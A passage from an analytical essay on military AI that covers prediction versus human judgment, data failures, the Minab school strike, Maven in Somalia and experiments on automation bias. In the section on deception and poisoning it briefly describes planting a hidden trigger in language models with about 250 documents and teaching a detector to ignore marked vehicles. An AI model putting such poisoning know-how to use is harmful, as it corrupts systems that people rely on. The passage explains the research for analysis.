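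Other experts disagreed at the time. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. The Eastport Study Group (1986), a panel the project's managers appointed, concluded that the software could be built.

Advances in software have since overcome some of Parnas's objections. Engineers now maintain programs of many millions of lines, and AI agents write and repair code. Parnas thought that researchers were far from proving even small software systems correct. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. AI can now write proofs that a computer checks. Parnas's doubts about AI have held up least well. He was judging programs that followed hand-written rules, and machine learning can do much that they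 could not, especially in recognizing objects.

Parnas's objections about the enemy have lasted better. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but Parnas said he would not know what a proof meant for missile defence, because nobody could specify the requirements. Machine learning does not remove this difficulty, since no one has examples of decoys an enemy has not yet used. An AI agent might repair a fault within minutes during an attack, but nobody could test the repair against a real attack before relying on it.

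How much this matters depends on how often a system is used in combat. Patriot batteries in Ukraine have faced ballistic missiles many times, so engineers can study one attack before the next. Lindsay treats the continuing difficulties of missile defence as support for Parnas's argument. They support it most strongly in the case of a large nuclear attack, which would come without rehearsal and probably only once.

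Lindsay also recalls Parnas's complaint that people had told him they knew the software could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. Lindsay sees the same incentives in military AI, where contractors and the offices that sponsor them gain from optimism and few people benefit from raising doubts.

### Larger staffs and more judgment in the lower ranks

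When people can define their judgment in advance, one decision by a senior commander can govern thousands of machines, which favours concentrating authority at the top. Otherwise, someone has to decide what to do with each new AI prediction, and that work spreads through the ranks. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this second effect to dominate in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay build on the idea of the "strategic corporal", which General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps put forward in 1999. Krulak argued that in complicated conflicts a junior leader's actions could have political consequences far beyond the battlefield. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a squad leader with AI tools has to judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, decide whether acting on it would serve the mission, and reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens.

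Headquarters would also change, because faster and more precise operations need closer coordination, and more units, agencies and allies have to agree on data and priorities. King (2023), in *AI At War*, agrees that AI suits simple decisions with very good data, and expects command posts to need their own data scientists, engineers and programmers. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* provides some historical support, describing how general staffs became more complex as they processed more information.

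Goldfarb and Lindsay see problems with involving more people in decisions. When many people contribute to a decision, "everyone is responsible, and no one is." More people can also block a decision, so a force may hesitate, or officials may trade favours to protect their own offices. Political leaders would get drawn into the details of targeting, and officers into arguments about political goals.

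The prediction of larger staffs is weaker than the prediction that judgment will matter more, because in the economic model judgment can gain value without employing more people. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) leaves open whether the effects on chains of command will improve or degrade decisions. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also predicts that war will need many people, but for a reason that would hold even if machines judged well. It argues that when two technologically equal powers fight for survival, they escalate until only large numbers of people can settle the war.

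### Johnson's stronger claim

Johnson is more skeptical of military AI than Goldfarb and Lindsay are. He doubts current AI can reliably complement commanders' decisions, let alone replace them, and he thinks even routine tasks become unsuitable for it in fast-moving combat.

Johnson's case starts with John Boyd, the American officer who devised the OODA loop. Goldfarb and Lindsay match the loop's "orient" step with prediction, but for Boyd that step also included culture and past experience, and it shaped what people noticed and how they decided. On this reading, a machine that orients a commander has already influenced the commander's judgment. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that software gains power over people when it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out.

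One of Johnson's examples shows how a prediction can depend on a judgment. A NATO command worked with a team at Johns Hopkins University on a digital assistant to help decide which casualties to treat first. It learned from injury records and casualty scores. If a bomb wounds soldiers, enemies and civilians together, somebody has to decide whether they all count equally, even though the task seems to have good data and an obvious goal. A medic under pressure may accept the assistant's ranking without noticing that it depends on that decision.

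Johnson also doubts that better training will prepare strategic corporals for their new work, because the technical and mental burden on them will probably be too great. He worries about "tactical generals" too, because a general who can watch a distant squad in real time will be tempted to direct it. The squad's officers will then get less practice in deciding for themselves, which they will need if the enemy jams the link. Close control also makes it harder for subordinates to resist a bad order or a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, resisted a false alarm in 1983 when he correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was wrong.

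Some of Johnson's reasons concern what machines lack, such as intuition and the ability to work out the best explanation of something new. Those reasons have weakened since 2022, when he was writing about AI built for single tasks. His argument about generals and corporals doesn't depend on them. It would also apply to very capable software, perhaps more strongly, because commanders would trust it more.

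### Useful work in the difficult cells

Recent systems have done useful work on tasks that the table assigns wholly or partly to people. The United States has used AI decision-support systems in its war against Iran (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026). The US Air Force has also tested AI planning tools against human staffs.

These cases do not refute the table, because Goldfarb and Lindsay put planning under human-machine teaming and so expected software to help there. They also describe the cells as comparative advantages, so a machine can be useful at a task that people still do better. In 2023, King observed that even Google and Amazon, with excellent data and stable surroundings, did not expect algorithms to make their strategic decisions.

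But this defence makes the table hard to test. If any useful system with a person nearby counts as teaming, no success in planning could count against the table. A fairer test would compare people alone, software alone, and the two together on tasks that require difficult judgment. The table would be wrong about planning if software alone did as well as software with a competent staff, and still did after the enemy or the mission changed.

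## How data limits military prediction

Goldfarb and Lindsay's table sorts tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse. However, a military prediction draws on three kinds of data: training examples, current information about the case, and feedback on whether earlier predictions were right. An army can have plenty of one kind and almost none of another.

### How each kind of data fails

Training examples are the past cases a system learned from, such as the labelled images used to build the drone crew's recognition software. There may be too few of them, people may have labelled them wrongly, or they may come from conditions unlike those of the war.

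Current information comes from live inputs and reference databases. An enemy can jam the drone crew's video or stage what the camera sees. Errors in databases, such as a headquarters' list of known sites along the road, are harder to notice. If a barracks becomes a clinic and nobody updates the entry, software that relies on it will label the clinic a barracks, however well it recognizes objects.

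One system's mistakes can also become another system's inputs. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who writes on automated warfare, gave an example in *Artificial Reason*, a Boston Review panel discussion from May 2026. She said that the software the Israeli military uses to translate Palestinians' intercepted communications constantly mistranslates words, and that these errors can cause others later in the targeting process. She gave no error rates.

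Feedback is often the hardest of the three to get. A bank learns that it approved a fraudulent payment when the customer complains. If the drone crew destroys the truck, it may not find out what the truck carried, because the wreck may be behind enemy lines and the people who know may be dead or have reason to lie. The crew also learns little about the trucks it let pass. If it counts every destroyed truck as a launcher until somebody proves otherwise, it records the software's mistakes as successes, and a system retrained on those records will repeat them.

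### Changed conditions, deception and poisoning

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions it is used in. A detector learns the patterns that accompany the label "tank" in its training examples, and some of those patterns belong to the setting, such as summer light, green fields or the height of the camera. In a snowy city, the detector may miss tanks or report tanks where there are none. Its confidence scores may not drop, so users may get no warning.

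The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites at second hand. Those models are years old. Goodfriend said that Maven still makes many errors in terrain unlike its training images, but again gave no figure.

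Enemies can cause distribution shift without trying to fool a model. In 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine began building metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. A detector trained on images from 2022 would have had no examples of tanks covered this way.

An enemy can also deceive a model by doing things its training data didn't cover. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes engineers who spent six days training a robot's detector on marines walking around it. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. Current models recognize far more than that detector did and would probably notice a moving box, so an enemy would need a better trick. Effective decoys also cost more when an army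 combines several sensors, because a decoy launcher then has to look right to a camera, reflect radar like a launcher and send out plausible radio signals.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a system learns from. An enemy might plant images in a public collection that teach a detector to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. The detector would pass its tests, then miss the marked vehicles in battle. A large training set does not necessarily prevent this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in language models with about 250 documents, and the number needed barely rose as the models and their training sets grew. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a military system with closely guarded data would be harder to poison. Nobody outside the armed forces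 can say how often poisoning happens in war, since attackers and victims would both have reason to keep it secret.

### Why a good system can give mostly false alerts

Suppose software scans 10,000 objects, of which 500 are real targets. It finds 90 percent of the targets, which gives 450 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,500 objects, which gives 475 false alerts. Only 49 percent of its alerts are correct, although a buyer told that it finds 90 percent of targets might have expected nearly every alert to be correct.

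If the weather or the enemy's camouflage changes and the software wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless objects, it produces 950 false alerts, and only 32 percent of all alerts are right. The table adds two more cases. In one, the software also finds only 60 percent of the targets. In the other, the software works as well as it did at first, but the army has already destroyed 400 of the 500 targets. The bottom row is based on an analyst taking ten minutes to check each alert.

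| | Original conditions | More false alarms | More false alarms and more misses | Most targets already destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 450 | 450 | 300 | 90 |
| False alerts | 475 | 950 | 950 | 475 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 49% | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| Minutes of checking per real target found | 21 | 31 | 42 | 63 |

Checking all the alerts takes 154 hours under the original conditions and 233 hours when the number of false alerts doubles. If the staff does not grow, the time for each alert falls from ten minutes to under seven. Even if analysts still wrongly approve only one in ten false alerts, they approve 95 of them instead of 48.

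The last column matters in a long campaign because success makes the remaining targets rarer. In July 2026, the head of US Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A force that keeps searching at that point should expect a growing share of its alerts to be false, even if its software performs as well as before.

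The drone commander in the earlier example needed about 71 percent confidence to strike. Neither 49 nor 32 percent is enough, so an alert from this system is a reason to look more closely. A second, equally accurate check with independent errors would leave 405 correct alerts and about 24 false ones, so 94 percent would be right. But the errors are often not independent. An analyst who checks an alert against the database the software used will repeat any mistake in it.

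### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Within two weeks, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the strike to an American "targeting error".

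The intended target of the US strike that hit an Iranian girls' school was a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from CNN, which spoke to three people familiar with the matter. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarized it in 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the school yard.

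According to the same account, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. Many lower-priority sites still had old entries, some a decade old. Both of the military's target databases indicated that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use, but senior commanders disregarded the warnings for expediency. Anadolu Agency's *CNN* adds that intelligence and military officials had exchanged messages about reviewing targets based on years-old intelligence.

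According to a June news report quoted in LampLighter's *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (2026), investigators also found that colleagues had missed an analyst's remarks and that some intelligence systems were not connected to one another.

The outdated entry was a failure of data, and neither better missiles nor better software that took the entry as given could have corrected it. If a force strikes 1,000 sites based on its records and 1 percent of those records are wrong, ten strikes will hit something other than the intended target. Images that could have corrected the entry existed, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

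Setting the warnings aside was a failure of judgment in the strict sense. Commanders knew, or could have known, that the entries were unreliable, and they had to weigh the harm of hitting the wrong building against the harm of waiting. It was reasonable to update the entries for launchers and aircraft first, because these could move and could kill American troops. But that did not justify striking unchecked sites on the first day, particularly a fixed building that would still have been there a week later.

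Nobody has published evidence of what AI contributed. O'Connor writes that press reports based on US officials' accounts list over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Maven supported the first day's strikes, but that does not show that it proposed this target or that anyone approved the target because of it. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Kevin Baker, a historian of computing who was on the Boston Review panel, has argued that blaming AI for the bombing drew attention away from more serious problems. He told the panel that such systems often hit the requested target precisely, which leaves open how people chose it.

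As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of an investigation into the strike, so the account of ignored warnings still rests on anonymous officials. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report from July, describes three stages in the military's usual assessment of a strike. The first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. A US official said a separate independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Its findings reached Central Command in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be made public (Stewart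 and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Two weeks after the strike, Lindsay wrote in the Georgia Tech article that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them. The Minab reports fit that view, but they also suggest a use for more automation. A program could have compared every entry with the latest satellite images and listed the sites that had changed, so that analysts could check them before the war. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

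### Early use of Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of whether civilian harm fell after Maven arrived in Somalia, one of the first places where the US military used the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that it arrived in December 2017, at an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table gives the numbers as Bot Mutiny reports them, with deaths per strike calculated from the first two rows.

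| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. Maven may have contributed to those 35 deaths by increasing the number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

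Other changes happened at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. According to an April 2019 report on SpaceWar, strikes surged as early as April 2017, eight months before Maven. The looser rules therefore applied for several months of the "before" period and two full years of the "after" period.

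Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the counts may not be consistent across the "after" period. More importantly, the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. Without it, nobody can compare strikes made with and without the software under the same rules.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis cannot show that Maven increased harm either, and Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept itself said it was "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Early Maven models had low accuracy in new terrain, but this does not help explain the civilian deaths, because the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone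 footage from Somalia.

One reason Manson's book gives for testing Maven in Somalia concerns judgment more than data. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and Manson writes that the risks of getting something wrong were lower. The risks were lower for the operation and the programme, but a false alert was as dangerous for Somalis under the drones as it would have been for people anywhere else.

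Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the figures. Bot Mutiny found no response from the Pentagon in the article. The military had earlier maintained that the same strikes killed almost no civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. However, the command's internal documents recorded allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

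### What armies find out about their mistakes

Even those two deaths were missing from the military's records for a year. The day after the strike, the military announced that it had killed five fighters and no civilians. SpaceWar reported that in April 2019 the military corrected this to four fighters and two civilians, blaming a "reporting error" that a review had found after pressure from Congress and Amnesty International. Software trained on the original record would have counted the strike as a complete success.

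Public information has since become scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The military may still keep such assessments for its own use. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes an August 2026 report, required by Congress, in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Such a late correction is useful to historians, but officers choosing targets in the meantime could not learn from it.

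In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that a survivor, Barakat, lost an arm and that two of his friends were killed. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but predicting whether it carried fighters required other data. The military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review, so the public does not know whether the strike was a success or a mistake.

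Commanders who keep such findings to themselves also limit what their own forces can learn. CNN's sources said Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews about Minab with only a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders still striking Iran. Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that it matters less whether a human or a machine made the decision.

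### Ukraine's archive of combat video

Ukraine has gone furthest in treating combat data as an asset. *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Reuters, December 2024) reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of battlefield video since 2022. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, described the video as food for AI, and the fighting was adding five or six terabytes a day.

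Ukraine's allies have few comparable recordings, because none of them has fought a war against a large modern army in recent decades. Before becoming Ukraine's defence minister in January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov called the data one of the "cards" his country could play in negotiations with its partners. Soon after taking office, he said Ukraine would let allies train AI models on it. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies, worked with Palantir on a secure data room where developers can train and test software for intercepting drones. Such an arrangement lets Ukraine share the benefit of the data while keeping control of the recordings.

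However, hours of video are a poor measure of an archive's value. People have to label the vehicles, and crews often cannot confirm what they hit. Most of the video comes from small drones over one front, so it would help less with ships in the Pacific or militias in a city. It also becomes outdated as each side changes its vehicles, camouflage and jamming in response to the other. Ukraine's lasting advantage may be its steady supply of new recordings, along with crews who can quickly report when a model has stopped working.

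### Simulation, synthetic images and pretrained models

Developers can now train a recognition system with far fewer combat images than they once needed. They can start with a model that has learned general visual features from hundreds of millions of civilian pictures and adapt it with a small number of labelled examples. They can also use synthetic images, such as computer renderings of a tank from many angles and in different weather. If these methods work well enough, combat data should be less scarce, and Ukraine's archive less valuable, than the argument implies.

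Simulation works best where physics determines the outcome. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a racing drone called Swift mainly in simulation, and it beat three human champions. They still needed real flights to measure how the drone and its camera differed from the simulated versions. A battle simulator differs more from reality because its designers have to decide how the enemy will behave, and a system trained in it learns to beat the enemy they imagined.

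Pretraining reduces the errors models make when conditions change, but it doesn't eliminate them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could identify what a place was used for, such as an educational institution or a military facility, from satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The model was right 53 percent of the time overall and 32 percent in its worst region. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) started from a model pretrained on captioned web images and raised accuracy in the worst region to about 50 percent. Models have improved greatly since then, and general-purpose systems can now describe almost any ordinary scene, so these figures understate what an army could achieve today.

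The objection is therefore strong for training examples but much weaker for the other two kinds of data. A pretrained model may be able to recognize a school and still need a recent picture of the building in question. Synthetic images cannot show whether last week's strikes hit the right people. Even a developer who trains a model entirely on synthetic images needs real ones to test it, and new ones whenever the enemy changes something.

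## When human judgment improves on machine prediction

Armed forces know that their data and software contain errors, and their usual safeguard is to have a person approve each strike. During the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to RTÉ. How well this safeguard works depends on what that person contributes, and "judgment" can mean three different contributions.

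### Three senses of judgment

In the strict sense, judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, which Goldfarb and Lindsay (Brookings, 2020) call "the specification of payoffs". An example is the number of civilian deaths that an army will accept to kill one enemy. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told reporters that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. In the Gaza war it was about 15 for one low-level Hamas member, according to soldiers' testimonies that the NZ Herald attributes to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organization. The military says that its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. Software helped estimate how many civilians were in an area, but people decided how many deaths to accept, and they would have had to decide that even with a more accurate estimate.

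Judgment can also mean assessing a situation. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, quote the Duke of Wellington, who described the business of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Goldfarb and Lindsay call such guessing prediction.

Judgment can also mean the authority to make a decision and answer for it. A person can hold this authority without assessing anything. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and their corrections make crashes more likely, but they remain responsible for the aircraft. Authority is less valuable when nobody can reconstruct the decision. Central Command first told Airwars there was no indication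 that AI had played a part in a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, then said it had no way of knowing.

The economic argument is about the value of judgment in the strict sense, but most experiments test how people assess a situation when a machine advises them. These experiments can't show directly whether cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable. They do test the assumption in the economists' model that people use predictions as well as the information allows.

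### Experiments with machine advice

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, and his colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

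Approval rates show whose information people act on but not whether they acted rightly, so we can't tell from the study whether the participants' caution about the machine would have saved civilians or spared legitimate targets. The same problem arises with explanations. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but participants may also have found the extra detail reassuring. A reader commented on the same page that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, people with the same information valued the outcomes differently, which is judgment in the strict sense.

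Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger with some university education, surveyed in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

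In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those rates cover all trials in these rounds, including many in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, but these figures probably overstate aversion to AI. The researchers counted advice as followed only if participants changed their answer to match it, so a cadet whose first answer was right seems to count as having rejected correct advice. If about half of the advice was correct, the cadets' figure implies that they rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Distrust is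 unlikely to explain all of those rejections, since cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and would usually have agreed with correct advice from the start.

The comparison between advisers is a better test of aversion to machines. Cadets switched after 6.5 percent of the AI's advice and 6.1 percent of the human analyst's, a difference small enough to be chance. They switched after 8.5 percent of the advice from well-tested advisers and 4.6 percent from advisers still in testing. They responded to evidence of reliability, and whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

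Kahn and her co-authors think military education may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets and the public also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The public also scored only 52 percent during practice, about the same as guessing, which means many of them had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

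An Australian experiment came closer to a combat task. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each officer watched 12 film clips in which a stranger appeared near the patrol. They could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those recognition software draws around objects, and some of the labels were wrong.

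Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one series of clips, participants made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A correct label might have prevented some of those mistakes, but participants seem to have trusted their eyes. This may be partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

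### A flawed plan as a starting point

The best-documented case of military staff deferring to a machine comes from a wargame. On July 18, 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team at the US Army War College plan a Pacific campaign with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. Using AI too soon had caused problems in earlier games, so the organizers discouraged the team from using it at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

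The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play the team noticed the flaw, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team adjusted so late that it nearly lost the game. They call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from one team, with no comparison group that planned without the machine, and teams of officers also cling to flawed plans that a colonel wrote. The model was also old by current standards, and a newer one might have accounted for the limits.

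The case is still useful because it shows what psychologists call anchoring, a form of reliance on a machine that the aircraft experiment did not measure. People who start from a proposal adjust it too little, even when they know the proposal is wrong. Participants at West Point had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the War College team had no plan of its own when Donovan supplied one.

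### How people can trust machines too much and too little

Automation bias means accepting wrong advice from a machine and algorithm aversion means rejecting right advice, so the same person can make both mistakes. Air defence crews have made both. In the friendly-fire errors of 2003, Patriot crews trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them, according to Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

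Whether people favor their own judgment or the machine's seems to depend on their circumstances. When they can see the object themselves, as the Australian trainees could, they tend to keep their own view. When a task is too large to work out unaided, such as planning a campaign, they have less to compare the machine's answer with. Visible stakes also matter, since the Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the system when many people might die.

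A review that Kahn and her co-authors cite found that people make more errors of automation bias with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the West Point experiment, much of the advice was wrong, and nobody took part for longer than a few minutes. The experiments therefore probably understate how much analysts come to trust a good system over months of use, for example after seeing it get 300 targets right in a row.

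They also leave out the institution around the analyst. The cadets did the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course mark, and it typically took them 12 minutes. No superior was demanding more targets, and nobody was tired or afraid. Staff ordered to accept the system's output may accept its errors without any bias of their own, as Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge. Surveys of attitudes are even further from combat. For example, in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at two US war colleges in 2023 what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers show what they believe about themselves.

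The experiments have an advantage over reports from the field because they assign advisers at random, so a difference in behaviour must come from the adviser or from chance. They give good reason to doubt that soldiers defer to machines by nature, but they are weak evidence that soldiers in a busy headquarters won't defer to them.

### When a reviewer adds something

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone gathered 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored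 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

People who are better at a task are usually better at noticing when the machine is wrong, so they can take its good advice and reject the rest. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so AI now beats people at more of the tasks. Losses were also concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as approving a target does, while results were better in tasks that required people to create something, such as text.

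The drone crew's payoffs show how a reviewer's value changes as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the farmers' trucks that the software flags as rocket launchers, but also rejects 10 percent of the real launchers. The payoff is again 10 for destroying a launcher and −10 for letting one go. The table gives the average payoff per flagged truck. Without a reviewer, the commander either strikes every flagged truck or holds fire, whichever has the higher average payoff.

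| Share of flagged trucks that are launchers | Value of killing a farmer | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −50 | −2 | 1.4 |
| 80% | −100 | −8 | −3.6 |
| 95% | −50 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 95% | −100 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

When 80 percent of the flagged trucks are launchers, the reviewer helps under both sets of values. At 95 percent, the same reviewer does harm if a farmer's death counts as −50, because most of the trucks the reviewer rejects are launchers, but still helps if the death counts as −100. How much human review a force should use therefore depends on judgment in the strict sense, meaning how the commander values the outcomes.

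A reviewer with information that the software lacks can help even a very accurate system. Talbert, an Army reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI, which was monitoring hotel cameras, failed to track a man who left through a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. When another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognized him by the uneven way he carried his weight. This was possible because the raw footage was still available and the analyst had time to watch it.

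### The time it takes to review a thousand targets

According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which Admiral Cooper called nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

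The table shows how much work it would take for one person to review each target. The shortest time comes from Gaza, where an Israeli intelligence officer said he gave each target 20 seconds.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers at work around the clock, first day | The same at 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 3 to 4 | About 1 |
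| 20 seconds | Under 6 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 63 people working one eight-hour shift. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer each spend half an hour on each target, it takes about 190. That is a small number for the US military, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that anyone skimped on review. Reviewers could also have examined fixed sites weeks before the war.

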